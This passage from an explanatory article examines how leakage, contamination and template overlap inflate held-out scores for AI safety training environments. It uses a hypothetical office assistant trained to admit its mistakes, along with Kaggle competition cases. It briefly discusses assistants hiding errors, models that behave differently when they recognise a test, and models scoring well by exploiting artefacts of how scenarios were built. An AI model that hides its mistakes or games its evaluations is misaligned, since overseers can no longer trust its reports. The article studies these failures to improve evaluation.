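# Data leakage and template overlap in the evaluation of AI safety training environments

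## What a held-out result is meant to show

A safety training environment is a set of scenarios with a scoring rule. AI developers build these environments to train a model towards a safe behaviour, such as admitting its own mistakes, and to measure how often the model behaves that way. They usually measure this on a held-out set, meaning scenarios they kept out of training. If the model misbehaves less often on this set than it did before training, they report an improvement.

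Part or all of that improvement can be an artefact. Information about the test can leak to the model or its developers, a well-known problem in machine-learning competitions. The test scenarios can also come from the same templates as the training scenarios, so a model may score well because it has practised on almost the same cases.

### Scenarios, scorers and templates

Current environments mostly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe the parts of an environment. A prompt sets the task. The model has a range of actions, such as running code, clicking buttons or searching documents. A grader, often a program or a second language model with a written rubric, scores the attempt. Training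 then uses the score to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Many training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so a task contributes nothing if every attempt gets the same score. An episode is one concrete scenario, run with the model and scored.

In a safety environment, the scorer grades conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) built one at OpenAI for *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. It covers fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. They gave a language model descriptions of one trait and one of twelve domains, such as health or law, and had it write a realistic conversation in which neither generic helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be adequate. Each conversation had its own rubric. In one, a user asks whether a clinical trial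 the assistant cited earlier really exists, and the rubric rewards a plain retraction.

Such data usually makes up a small part of the training mixture. The OpenAI team set it at 5%, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports the same fixed weight for a safety environment that mixes single questions, longer conversations, tool use and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its rules). The datasets can also be small in absolute terms. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, uses 2,353 training cases, of which 2,000 are harmful, 235 are ambiguous and 118 are harmless. The harmless cases are included to keep the model from refusing everything.

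Writing even a few thousand scenarios by hand is expensive. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single commissioned task, mostly in coding and office work. At that rate, 2,000 scenarios would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Templates are much cheaper. A template is a scenario with slots for names, companies, tools or stakes, which a short program can fill as often as the developer likes. A language model can write the program. *TRACE* (2026), which trains agents on skills they lack, includes a prompt for a language model to design a whole environment of procedurally generated scenarios, including the rewards.

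Suppose a company wants an office assistant, a language model with access to email, calendars and spreadsheets, that admits its mistakes. In every episode the assistant has made a mistake and has a chance to hide it. The developers start from 10 seed scenarios, the original ideas, such as the assistant overwriting a colleague's figures or sending an invoice to the wrong client. They write 4 templates from each seed scenario. The overwritten figures might come up in a status report to a manager, a handover note, a reply to the colleague who lost them, or a weekly log. They give each template 50 fillings, with different people, firms, files and sums of money. That makes 40 templates and 10 × 4 × 50 = 2,000 episodes. The scorer records whether the assistant disclosed the mistake or hid it. Before training, the assistant hides it in 600 episodes, or 30%.

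### The split and the assumption behind it

A large model can memorise its training cases, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on others. The standard remedy is to train on one part of the cases and test on the rest, usually split at random. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), a training environment for agents, has a random split of 1,000 training tasks and 150 test tasks.

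The procedure assumes that training and test cases are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they all come from one fixed distribution and that drawing one case does not affect which others are drawn. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption matters. A model learns correlations and has no special mechanism for separating causes from coincidences. If the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, every correlation that held in training, including the coincidental ones, holds again in the test, and the test score is a reasonable estimate of performance on further cases from that distribution.

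A held-out result applies only to the source from which the held-out examples were drawn. If the developers of the office assistant shuffle their 2,000 episodes and set some aside, the held-out episodes are a fair sample of fillings of those 40 templates. They are a poor sample of the ways an office assistant can go wrong, because the templates cover only 10 such ways. The large number of episodes makes this easy to miss. To guard against this, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) requires at least 25 separately graded samples in a safety benchmark and counts a template-generated set by its underlying scenarios rather than by its expanded rows. Under that rule, the office environment has 40 samples if each template counts as a scenario, but only 10, which is too few, if only seed scenarios count.

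### Situations nobody wrote down

A safety developer wants to know what the model will do once real people use it, in situations that no one on the team imagined. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes two senses in which a situation can be new. System-centric generalization requires only that the situation be new to the system, while developer-aware generalization requires that it also be new to the system's developer. A held-out office episode is new only in the first sense, because the people who wrote the training scenarios also wrote it. Chollet raised the same objection when researchers began testing game-playing agents on unseen levels of a game. He pointed out that these levels were still fresh samples from a known distribution, and that a real test of flexibility would need a substantially new task.

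Sculley and colleagues make a similar distinction for today's generative models, between generalization to independent draws and novelty-based generalization, which means doing well on tasks that the system never encountered in training or development. They picture a small ring around each training example, and a test example counts only if it falls outside all the rings. An office episode that differs from a training episode only in the client's name would fall well inside one. The weakness of this idea is that they leave open how to measure similarity and how much of it is too much, so two developers can disagree in good faith about whether a test was novel.

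It may be better to think of distance from the training data in several directions at once. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum essay by someone who spent two decades in a lab that modelled brain function with neural networks, uses the example of a network that learns to recognise certain forks. Showing it the same forks under different lighting is an independent-draw test. A new fork of similar design is slightly outside the training data, and *Broadening the training set for alignment* places most AI evaluations about there, although this is an impression and not based on a count. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far outside. A four-tined fork is an awkward case in between if the network trained on three and five tines, because it has plenty of neighbouring examples but none with the right number of tines. For the office assistant,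 a new company name is like a change of lighting. A mistake that the assistant discovers weeks later, while working for a different manager who would lose a bonus over it, is closer to the wooden fork.

The independent-draw test still has value. Chollet grants that a task-specific score is the right measure when the system's whole purpose is to handle the task as specified. A company whose assistant only filled in one kind of report could build its templates from that report and mostly trust the held-out score. Statistical theory also provides error bars for independent draws, but not for a hand-picked collection of novel cases.

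Some developers hold out whole problem generators. *RLVE* (2025), which trains language models on automatically checkable problems, reserves 50 of its 400 generators for the test and draws 50 problems from each, giving 2,500 test problems from generators the model did not train on. This is a stronger test than a random split of all the problems, but it falls short of Chollet's stricter standard because the 50 generators belong to the same suite as the other 350.

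### The quantity wanted and the quantity measured

The difference is easier to handle in symbols. Let $h_0(x)$ be the probability that the untrained model misbehaves in situation $x$, and $h_1(x)$ the same probability after training. Let $Q$ be the distribution of situations that the model will meet in deployment. The developer wants to know the average fall in misbehaviour over $Q$:

$$\Delta_Q = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,[\,h_0(x) - h_1(x)\,].$$

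What the developer can compute is the fall over a held-out set $S$ of $n$ episodes, where $y_0(x)$ and $y_1(x)$ equal 1 if the model in question misbehaved in episode $x$ and 0 if it did not:

$$\hat{\Delta}_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in S}\,[\,y_0(x) - y_1(x)\,].$$

Now write $D$ for the distribution of episodes that the environment's templates produce, and $\Delta_D$ for the average fall over it. The error in the reported result then has two parts:

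$$\hat{\Delta}_S - \Delta_Q = (\hat{\Delta}_S - \Delta_D) + (\Delta_D - \Delta_Q).$$

The first bracket contains sampling error, which shrinks with more episodes, and any adaptation of the model to the particular episodes in $S$. The second bracket is the difference between the templates and the real world, and generating more episodes from the same templates does not reduce it.

This breakdown is adapted from one that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) applied to image recognition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed, and the models with the best original scores lost the least, which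 is evidence against years of tuning to the old test sets as the cause. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder, which is the second kind of gap. If carefully repeating the original procedure can still lower accuracy by more than ten points, moving from a template to a working office could plausibly lower it further.

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, but absolute scores do not. That is enough for benchmark builders, who mostly want to know which model is better. A safety developer needs the absolute score, because an assistant that hides a tenth of its errors is a different product from one that hides a quarter. Rankings can also be less reliable than they look. Hardt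 warns that comparisons between language models go wrong when one model has prepared for the test more than the other. This is always the case when a safety environment is used to compare a trained model with an untrained one, because only the trained model has practised on the templates.

Jagadeesh and colleagues report both kinds of result. On held-out conversations from their own generator, the trained model scored 0.607, against 0.406 for a comparison model with the same amount of training compute. They then ran 53 evaluations that other people or teams had built independently, with different formats and grading. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The scales differ, so one cannot subtract one figure from the other, but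 the second set of results is much better evidence about $\Delta_Q$. That evidence still comes from tests, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### Leakage, contamination, template overlap and overfitting

Leakage occurs when training, development or scoring uses information that would not legitimately be available when the model is given a new case. For example, if an engineer reads transcripts of failed test episodes and rewrites the training scenarios to match, the test has leaked, even though no test episode entered the training data.

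Contamination is leakage in which a model's training data includes test material or text about it. It would affect the office environment if someone posted the scenarios online and a later model trained on that page.

Template overlap means that training and test episodes differ in wording or details but share a template or a seed scenario. Sculley and colleagues count near duplicates as a kind of leakage, but a separate name is useful because keeping a test set secret does not prevent the overlap. A secret test set can still consist entirely of near-copies of the training episodes.

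A developer can overfit to a test by using it repeatedly, even if they see only the scores. One who trains thirty versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the best held-out result has partly selected for luck. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warned that this happens easily when each new attempt depends on earlier results. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of use, demoting the one used to a validation set, meaning data used to choose between versions. Chen and colleagues had picked their final training methods by score on a held-out benchmark, so they classed that benchmark as validation data for this purpose. For the test they used Petri, an audit in which another model invents new scenarios over several turns. They had not used Petri to select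 anything.

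## Leakage and the record of machine-learning competitions

Machine-learning competitions have left a long public record of held-out scores inflated by data leakage. In a typical competition, the organisers publish training cases with the answers and test cases without them. Teams submit predictions for the test cases, and the organisers score these against the hidden answers. Many competitions run on Kaggle, which Google owns. Because prizes and reputations are at stake, teams use anything in the data that raises their score, which exposes leaks that a single developer might never notice.

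### What counts as leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the quantity a model has to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether information is legitimate depends on the model's purpose and when it has to make its prediction. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, gives the example of a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether a patient took drugs for it. A doctor who wants to know which new patients are at risk does not have that information yet. If the purpose were to find missing diagnoses in old records, the same information would be legitimate.

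Leaked information can reach a model through the features of a case, as with the blood-pressure drugs, or through the examples used to build the model. A little notation makes both conditions exact. For a test case with features $x$ and target $y$, let $L(y)$ be everything that someone could legitimately know when the prediction is due. Let $M$ be everything that shaped the model, including its training examples and the developers' choices. The test is free of leakage if, for every test case,

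$$x \subseteq L(y) \quad \text{and} \quad M \subseteq L(y).$$

Kaufman and colleagues recommend a "learn-predict separation" to meet the condition on $M$. The modeller allows only legitimate information into learning and keeps learning separate from prediction. This works when the modeller controls how the data are collected. For other situations, Kaufman and colleagues offer ways to detect a leak afterwards.

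*REFORMS* uses a broader definition, under which leakage is any spurious relationship between features and target that arises from collecting, sampling, pre-processing or modelling the data. The failures then fall into three groups:

- Training and test data are not cleanly separated. There may be no test set at all, the same records may appear on both sides, or someone may have processed or selected features on all the data together.
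- The model uses features that it should not have, such as a proxy for the answer.
- The test set does not represent the cases that the claim is about. It may come from an earlier period than the training data, include the same patients, or leave out the difficult cases.

The last group goes beyond Kaufman and colleagues' definition, because a test can be unrepresentative even when no information passes from it to the model. Template overlap belongs in this group because it is a dependence between training and test cases.

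The definition has to be adapted for a safety environment, where the model must behave well rather than predict a label. Suppose the developers of the office assistant add to their 2,000 episodes another 500 in which the assistant has made no mistake, so that it does not learn to confess to errors it never made. The hidden fact in each episode is now whether it contains a mistake to disclose, which the assistant can legitimately discover by checking its work. A leak would be some other sign of a mistake that exists only because of how the developers built the episodes. The assistant could learn to disclose when the sign is present and earn an excellent held-out score. In a real office the sign would be missing, and the assistant might go on hiding its mistakes.

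### How much a leak can add

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates leakage with random data. A program creates 200 cases, each with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a random yes-or-no answer, so no model can do better than about 50%. The program then picks the 25 columns that best match the answers, using all 200 cases, and only afterwards splits the cases into training and test sets. A standard model reaches 76% accuracy on the test set because the test answers helped to choose the columns, even though no test case was used to train the model. Yang and colleagues also wrote a tool that detects three common forms of leakage in code, and it found leakage in nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public data-science notebooks.

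Many leaks do much less damage. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets, each time training the same type of model on the same split with and without a leak. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Replacing each category with its average answer, calculated with the test answers included, raised AUC by 2.4 percentage points on average. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set raised it by 1.5 points. Leaks that exposed only the test inputs, as when the modeller rescaled all the data together, had an average effect close to zero.

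The effect of copied test cases also depended on the model: it was 2.6 points for random forests, which can fit very specific patterns, and 0.7 points for logistic regression, which is much less flexible. Sharma studied small tables and classical methods, so the size of these effects does not carry over to language models, and Sharma warns that real leaks can be far larger. The difference between the two methods is still a bad sign for safety environments, because large language models are very flexible.

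### Stock prices and Flickr friendships

Kaufman and colleagues point to two competitions that had recently caused controversy. In the 2010 contest of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, teams had to predict whether a stock price would rise or fall over the next hour. They had 609 variables, most of them recorded every five minutes. A trader would have data only up to the time of the prediction, but the contestants also had later data, including prices from the hour they were supposed to predict. According to IEOR Tools' *INFORMS Data Mining Competition leaders used Open Source software* (2010), a blog post by a participant, most of the top finishers used this future information.

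The results in KDnuggets' *Predicting stock price movements (over 60 minutes)* (2010) include two rankings of the 147 entries, one overall and one for entries "not using future information". The two rankings have no top-three entry in common. Only the second ranking matters to someone who wants to forecast prices, and the organisers could compile it only if they knew how each team had made its predictions. An office scenario would have a similar flaw if the assistant's files included an email, dated after the decision, in which the manager discovers the mistake. Disclosing the mistake after reading that email would show very little about the assistant's honesty.

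The answers to the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge on Kaggle were available on a public website. The organisers had copied part of a social network, with 1.1 million accounts and 7.2 million links, and replaced the account names with random numbers. They gave contestants a further 8,960 pairs of accounts, half of them real links that had been held back and half fake, and asked them to tell the two apart from the structure of the network. During the contest, contestants learned on the forum that the network was Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose links anyone could look up.

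Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, describe how they used this to win. They made their own, larger copy of the Flickr network, then had to work out which Flickr user each numbered account was. They started with the accounts that had the most incoming links, because these stand out even in a partial copy. The top 30 accounts in each copy had 27 users in common. They matched ten of these accounts by eye, comparing how much the incoming links of different accounts overlapped. A program then extended the matching, pairing two accounts when enough of their neighbours already matched. It identified both accounts in 64.7% of the test pairs, and the team could look up the answers for those pairs.

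For their final entry, Narayanan and colleagues looked up the answers for the 57% of pairs where they trusted the match most. They also looked up another 19%, for which several candidate matches all gave the same answer. For the rest they used an ordinary prediction model trained on test answers recovered from Flickr, which reached an AUC of only 0.881 on those pairs. The full entry reached 0.981, compared with 0.969 for the runners-up, Cukierski, Yang and Hamner, who used prediction alone.

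The winning entry was only slightly ahead of another strong one on the leaderboard, so its score alone did not reveal that the team had looked up most of the answers. The organisers learned this from the team, which told them during the contest and offered to withdraw, and they accepted the method. Narayanan and colleagues warned that a less scrupulous team could train on recovered answers just to close a small gap, and that inspecting its code might not reveal this. A model with internet access could similarly look up answers in a safety environment that used lightly disguised real incidents, although this is an analogy and not a documented case.

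Experienced competitors already knew about leakage. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues described their wins in two 2008 medical contests in *Medical Data Mining*, and made leakage one of the paper's three main topics. They discussed its effect on both competitions and proof-of-concept projects.

### How the making of a dataset gives away the answers

Sculley and colleagues, nearly all of them Kaggle staff, reviewed more than a decade of the platform's competitions and explained how several leaks worked. Each leak has a possible counterpart in the office environment. These are analogies that suggest where a developer might look.

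The SETI Breakthrough Listen competition asked teams to find signs of extraterrestrial technology in radio-telescope recordings. The organisers made the positive cases by adding synthetic signals to real recordings. They processed the files class by class and did not reset the timestamps, so competitors could predict the class from a file's date. The office developers would make the same error if they generated all the episodes with mistakes on Monday and all the harmless ones on Tuesday, and left the files' creation dates visible to the assistant.

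The same competition had a subtler leak. The organisers tried to match the average and spread of the synthetic signals to those of the background, but the code that produced the signals stored numbers with 16 bits, while the background used 32. The rounding left a minute difference in average and spread, which was enough to separate the classes. A similar leak could arise in the office environment if one language model wrote the ordinary emails and another wrote the passages that contain a mistake. The developers could match the two for length and tone and still leave a difference in punctuation or vocabulary that a model might learn. Sculley and colleagues consider all synthetic data highly prone to such artefacts, and most safety scenarios are synthetic.

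In the TalkingData competition on mobile advertising fraud, the order of the rows leaked the labels. When several events had the same timestamp, the positive ones always came after the negative ones. A scenario writer can easily introduce a similar leak by always putting the assistant's mistake in the last entry of the activity log. The assistant could then score well by owning up to whatever is in the last entry, without learning to review the rest.

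Random shuffling, the obvious remedy for such patterns, can also leak information. In the Predict AI Model Runtime competition, teams had to rank running times in five collections of data. The organisers shuffled two of the collections with the same random seed, the starting number that determines a random-number generator's output. Teams found they could improve their scores by applying the order of one collection to the other. A program that fills office templates could have the same fault if it restarted the generator with the same seed before choosing the names and again before deciding which episodes contain a mistake. Certain names would then always go with a mistake, including in the held-out episodes, since the same program produced them.

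The leak in the LANL Earthquake Prediction competition came from a research paper, not the data files. The paper had already described the test data, with summary statistics and a graph, and a few teams found and used it. The office developers could cause the same problem by publishing a paper that describes their held-out scenarios, including the fact that 80% of them contain a mistake. That paper could contaminate a later model even if the scenarios stayed secret.

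Sculley and colleagues list many more leaks from real competitions, all of which had competent and careful organisers. In medical data, the model of scanner correlated with disease prevalence, and some photographs of skin had a hand-drawn circle around the suspicious spot. Some teams worked out how the organisers had generated synthetic data and ran the process in reverse.

In a competition, a person usually has to notice a pattern to exploit it, and with thousands of people looking, someone often mentions it on the forum. In reinforcement learning, a model can come to depend on a timestamp or a turn of phrase without anyone at the company knowing that the cue exists.

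### Public and private leaderboards

Most of the leaks above were in the data from the start. A competition also gives out information while it runs, because teams want to know how they are doing. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, calls this dynamic leakage, as opposed to static leakage from preparing the data.

In a small example from Whitehill, a contestant works out every answer on a test from a single score. The test has four cases, and the contestant submits 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 as their probabilities of being positive. The organisers report an AUC of 0.75. Of the sixteen possible sets of answers, only the one in which the first and third cases are positive and the other two are negative gives that score, so the contestant can resubmit and get everything right. On larger tests, the number of answer sets that fit a given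 score grows exponentially, and full reconstruction soon becomes impractical. But a contestant who has an AUC of 0.985 on 100 cases, and knows that 55 of them are positive, can still be certain of 24 answers.

Contestants can also use many scores together, and for this they need no model at all. Suppose a test has $n$ yes-or-no cases, half of them positive, and a team submits $k$ answer sheets filled in at random. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and some slightly below. The team reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which leaves it with $k$ sheets that are all slightly better than chance. Each answer on them is now correct with probability of about $\tfrac{1}{2} + 0.4/\sqrt{n}$. The team then takes a majority vote on each case, and the vote is correct on a share of the cases of roughly

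$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 cases, 100 random sheets give an accuracy of about 60% and 1,000 sheets give about 79%. The team has learned nothing that would help with any other case.

Organisers protect themselves by splitting the test set into two parts. During the competition, teams see their scores on the public part, which make up the public leaderboard. The final ranking uses the private part, which the organisers score once, at the end. The voting trick does not help on the private part, because the public scores contain no information about the private answers, so the team's score falls back to 50%. Kaggle also limits how many entries a team can submit per day, although some contestants have got around such limits by registering extra accounts. The two parts are not always fully separate. In the Flickr contest,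 the public leaderboard used a random fifth of the test pairs, but the final score covered all of them.

### Why repeated scoring has done little harm on Kaggle

If scores leak information about the test, teams that submit entries for months should fit the public part and fall in the ranking on the private part. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in more than one hundred Kaggle competitions. In each, many contestants had repeatedly tested their work on the public part, and the private part, used only once, had decided the final ranking. They compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting across different kinds of data, models and scoring rules. The result surprised them, and Sculley and colleagues, who have inside knowledge of these competitions, write that they were surprised too.

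The finding is compatible with the arithmetic of the voting trick, which describes someone who submits nonsense to extract answers. Most contestants are trying to build a better model, and a change that really improves the model helps on both parts of the test. Besides intent, the number of scores relative to the number of test cases also matters, which is the ratio $k/n$ in the formula. The public part of the Flickr test had about 1,800 pairs, and a team with a daily limit and nine weeks would have needed a great many submissions per day to bring $k$ close to that number.

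A safety developer may be in a much worse position, because it has no daily limit on testing its own model and its held-out sets can be small. A team that scores 100 versions of the office assistant on held-out episodes from its 10 seed scenarios, changing the training after each score, has seen ten times as many scores as it has seed scenarios. The good record of Kaggle competitions is weak evidence that this would be harmless. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) treats indirect leakage through reported scores as a separate problem in organising a new competition, and discusses a "sealed exam" format.

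There is also a limit to what any comparison of public and private scores can reveal. Let $g$ be the score that a model would get if nothing had leaked. Let $\lambda$ be what it gains from a leak that is present throughout the data, such as the timestamps in the SETI files, and let $\alpha$ be what it gains by adapting to the public part. Apart from chance variation,

$$\text{public} = g + \lambda + \alpha, \qquad \text{private} = g + \lambda, \qquad \text{public} - \text{private} = \alpha.$$

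Roelofs and colleagues measured something close to $\alpha$ and found it to be small, but their method could not have detected $\lambda$ however large it was, because the leak cancels out when the two scores are compared. In the Flickr contest, for example, the winners could look up pairs in every part of the test, so a private score on fresh pairs from the same network would have looked just as good. Similarly, if the office developers split their episodes at random and the assistant does equally well on two held-out parts, they can conclude that they have not overfitted to one of them, but they still cannot tell whether the assistant has learned to admit mistakes or to recognise how their program writes mistakes.

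### Are competitions the gold standard?

Sculley and colleagues conclude that competitions are the gold standard for rigour in evaluating generative AI. Their strongest argument is that competitions have found practical ways to test models on data that did not exist when the models were trained, which is the surest way to keep test data out of the training data.

In the CAFA 5 competition, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before any laboratory had established the answer. The organisers waited several months for new laboratory results and then scored the predictions against them. For the Konwinski Prize, teams submit systems that fix software bugs. The organisers freeze the systems for three months and then test them on bugs that people reported during that time. When new data do not arise naturally, experts can write new problems, as an international team of mathematicians did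 for the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Kaggle can also run the submitted models on its own machines without network access, so that contestants never see the test. All the teams face the new task at the same time, so it is equally new to everyone.

These defences work well against contamination and against adapting to the test, but less well against flaws in how the organisers made the data. The leaks described above all come from competitions, and Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that a competition has more ways to go wrong than to go right. They argue that thousands of teams find a leak quickly and share it, so everyone can then deal with it. Featured competitions in one year had a median of 1,400 forum messages each, which gives this some support. But a team that keeps quiet about a leak has an advantage, and nobody knows how many leaks went unreported. The claim also comes from people who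 worked for the leading competition platform, so independent evidence would be useful.

The best evidence would be that winning solutions also work outside the competition. Sculley and colleagues describe one case in detail, the OpenVaccine challenge, where teams predicted how quickly mRNA vaccine molecules break down. In four weeks the teams improved on the best existing method by 25%, and the organisers then confirmed that the solutions also worked on much longer molecules than any in the competition data. This was a real test on different material, but it is only one success, and Sculley and colleagues themselves list how competition results relate to real-world performance as a question for future research.

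Some of the advantages are hard to carry over to safety training. New software bugs appear every day and come with a way of checking the fix. There is no similar supply of situations in which an office assistant could hide a mistake and the truth is known, so someone has to invent them, which is how artefacts get in. Thousands of outsiders also study a competition's training data for months, whereas a safety environment is often seen only by the team that built it.

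Sculley and colleagues propose to treat an evaluation as leaked from the moment anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. Under that rule, no published benchmark can stay trustworthy for long. They accept the loss of reproducibility in exchange for robustness, and want to replace fixed datasets that anyone can rerun with procedures that anyone can repeat with new data. The rule also causes trouble for secret tests, since testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers and trusting the company not to keep them.

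Keeping test scenarios secret prevents contamination, but it also keeps outsiders from checking them, which is a serious drawback for safety claims. If a company reports that its assistant now hides 5% of its mistakes, down from 30%, and does not release the scenarios, outsiders cannot search them for the kind of flaw that competitors found in the SETI files. One compromise is to publish part of the test, as the FACTS Grounding benchmark described by Sculley and colleagues does with half of its test set. Researchers can study the public half for artefacts, and a model that does much better on that half than on the private one has probably trained on it. An artefact in both halves would not produce such a gap, so researchers still have to look for it in the published scenarios.

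## Template overlap and why it inflates scores

The office developers could avoid every leak described so far and still have template overlap between their training and test episodes. Two arrangements that are both called "held-out" allow this overlap.

### New fillings and new templates

More commonly, the test cases are the training templates filled in with new details. Suppose in training the assistant overwrote Maria's sales figures at a furniture company and then wrote a status report to her manager. In the test, it overwrites Tom's stock counts at a bakery and again writes a status report to the manager. The people, the firm and the numbers are new, but the situation and the right response are the same.

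In the stricter arrangement, the developers hold out whole templates but write them from the same seed scenarios as the training templates. The assistant might train on the status report, the handover note and the weekly log, then be tested on the reply to the colleague who lost the figures. That kind of message is new to it, but it has practised admitting in the other three that it overwrote figures, and it may have learned nothing broader than to mention overwritten figures.

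A random split of the episodes almost always produces the first arrangement. Suppose the developers put a random 20% of their 2,000 episodes into the test. A test episode has an unseen template only if the other 49 fillings of that template also landed in the test. Each of them does so with a probability of about 0.2, so the chance is roughly

$$0.2^{49} \approx 6 \times 10^{-35}.$$

Even with 5 fillings per template instead of 50, the chance would be $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, so on average this would happen in fewer than one of the 400 test episodes.

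Splitting the templates at random, instead of the episodes, has a similar problem one level up. If the developers hold out 8 of the 40 templates, a seed scenario is new to the assistant only if all four of its templates are among the 8. The probability that this happens to even one of the 10 seed scenarios is

$$10 \times \binom{36}{4} \Big/ \binom{40}{8} \approx 0.8\%.$$

In more than 99% of such splits, therefore, every test template has a sibling in the training set.

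### How large the overstatement is

To see what is at stake, suppose the developers set aside three tests before they train the assistant. They leave out 2 of the 10 seed scenarios completely. From each of the other 8 they leave out one template, and from each of the remaining 24 templates they leave out 10 fillings. This leaves 960 episodes for training. Before training, the assistant hides its mistake in 30% of the episodes in each test. These are invented results for the trained assistant:

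| Test | Test episodes | Mistakes hidden after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fillings of training templates | 240 | 2% | 28 points |
| New templates from training seed scenarios | 400 | 20% | 10 points |
| New seed scenarios | 400 | 26% | 4 points |

The same model improved by 28, 10 or 4 percentage points, depending on the test. Developers who ran only the test with the 28-point gain would report that they had nearly eliminated the problem.

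How far a result is from the truth depends on what the assistant meets in deployment. Sort all situations into familiar groups, which also occur in training, and new groups. A group can be a template or a seed scenario. Let $G_f$ be the gain on familiar groups and $G_n$ the gain on new ones. If a share $s$ of the test episodes and a share $p$ of the deployment situations come from familiar groups, then

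$$\text{reported gain} = s\,G_f + (1-s)\,G_n, \qquad \text{actual gain} = p\,G_f + (1-p)\,G_n,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{overstatement} = (s-p)\,(G_f - G_n).$$

The derivation assumes that familiar test episodes are typical of familiar situations in deployment, and that new test episodes are typical of new situations. This is optimistic for a synthetic test, which will differ from a real office in other ways too.

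With a random split, $s$ is 1. If none of the assistant's real mistakes resembles a training scenario, $p$ is 0 and the developers overstate the gain by 28 − 4 = 24 points. If a quarter of the real mistakes match a training template and the rest are of entirely new kinds, the actual gain is 10 points and they overstate it by 18.

A test can also understate the gain. If the assistant only ever fills in the reports behind the templates, $p$ is 1 and a test of new seed scenarios puts the gain 24 points too low. A stricter split is better only if the deployment contains new situations.

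Most deployments will mix all three levels in the table. If $s_k$ and $p_k$ are the shares of level $k$ in the test and in deployment, and $G_k$ is the gain at that level, the test overstates the actual gain by $\sum_k (s_k - p_k)\,G_k$. If 10% of real situations match a training template, 20% match only a training seed scenario and 70% are new, the actual gain is 7.6 points. The test on new fillings overstates it by 20.4 points and the test on new templates by 2.4, while the test on new seed scenarios understates it by 3.6.

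Because the overstatement is a product, overlap does not inflate the score if the model gains as much on new groups as on familiar ones. Developers can count $s$ in their own files and make an informed guess at $p$, but they need an experiment to measure $G_f - G_n$.

There is a general reason to expect this difference to be positive. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, describe it for biochemical data, where proteins descend from common ancestors and chemists make many variants of one promising molecule. Such a dataset comes about in two steps. Nature or the chemist first draws a group $g$ from a distribution of groups $\mathcal{G}$, and then draws several members $x$ from that group:

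$$g_i \sim \mathcal{G}, \qquad x_{i1}, \dots, x_{iN_i} \sim \mathcal{D}_{|g_i}.$$

Members of a group look alike and tend to share the property that the model has to predict, so the model can learn to recognise the group and predict its average without learning what produces the property. This works for new members of groups seen in training but fails for members of new groups. In the office environment, each seed scenario corresponds to a group.

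Lavertu and colleagues also wrote a program that keeps related samples on the same side of a split. On 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids), its splits led to lower test scores than a random split or a standard clustering tool. They call the lower scores more realistic. This is plausible, but the lower scores alone do not prove it, because a split can also lower scores by removing useful examples from the training set.

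### Repeated queries in text-to-SQL

Researchers who build text-to-SQL systems encountered template overlap years ago. These systems turn English questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. "Which rivers run through Ohio?" and "Name the rivers in Texas" need the same query with a different state, so the query is a template with a slot for the state.

Researchers usually split text-to-SQL datasets by question, so the same SQL query could appear in both the training and test sets with different names in it. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, compared this with a split by query. They replaced the names in each query with variables, merged queries that were then identical, and put each query and all its questions in the same set.

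On Advising, a set of students' questions about university courses, a neural network that could copy words from the question had an accuracy of 70% under the question split and close to zero under the query split. On GeoQuery, a set of questions about American geography, its accuracy fell from 71% to 20%.

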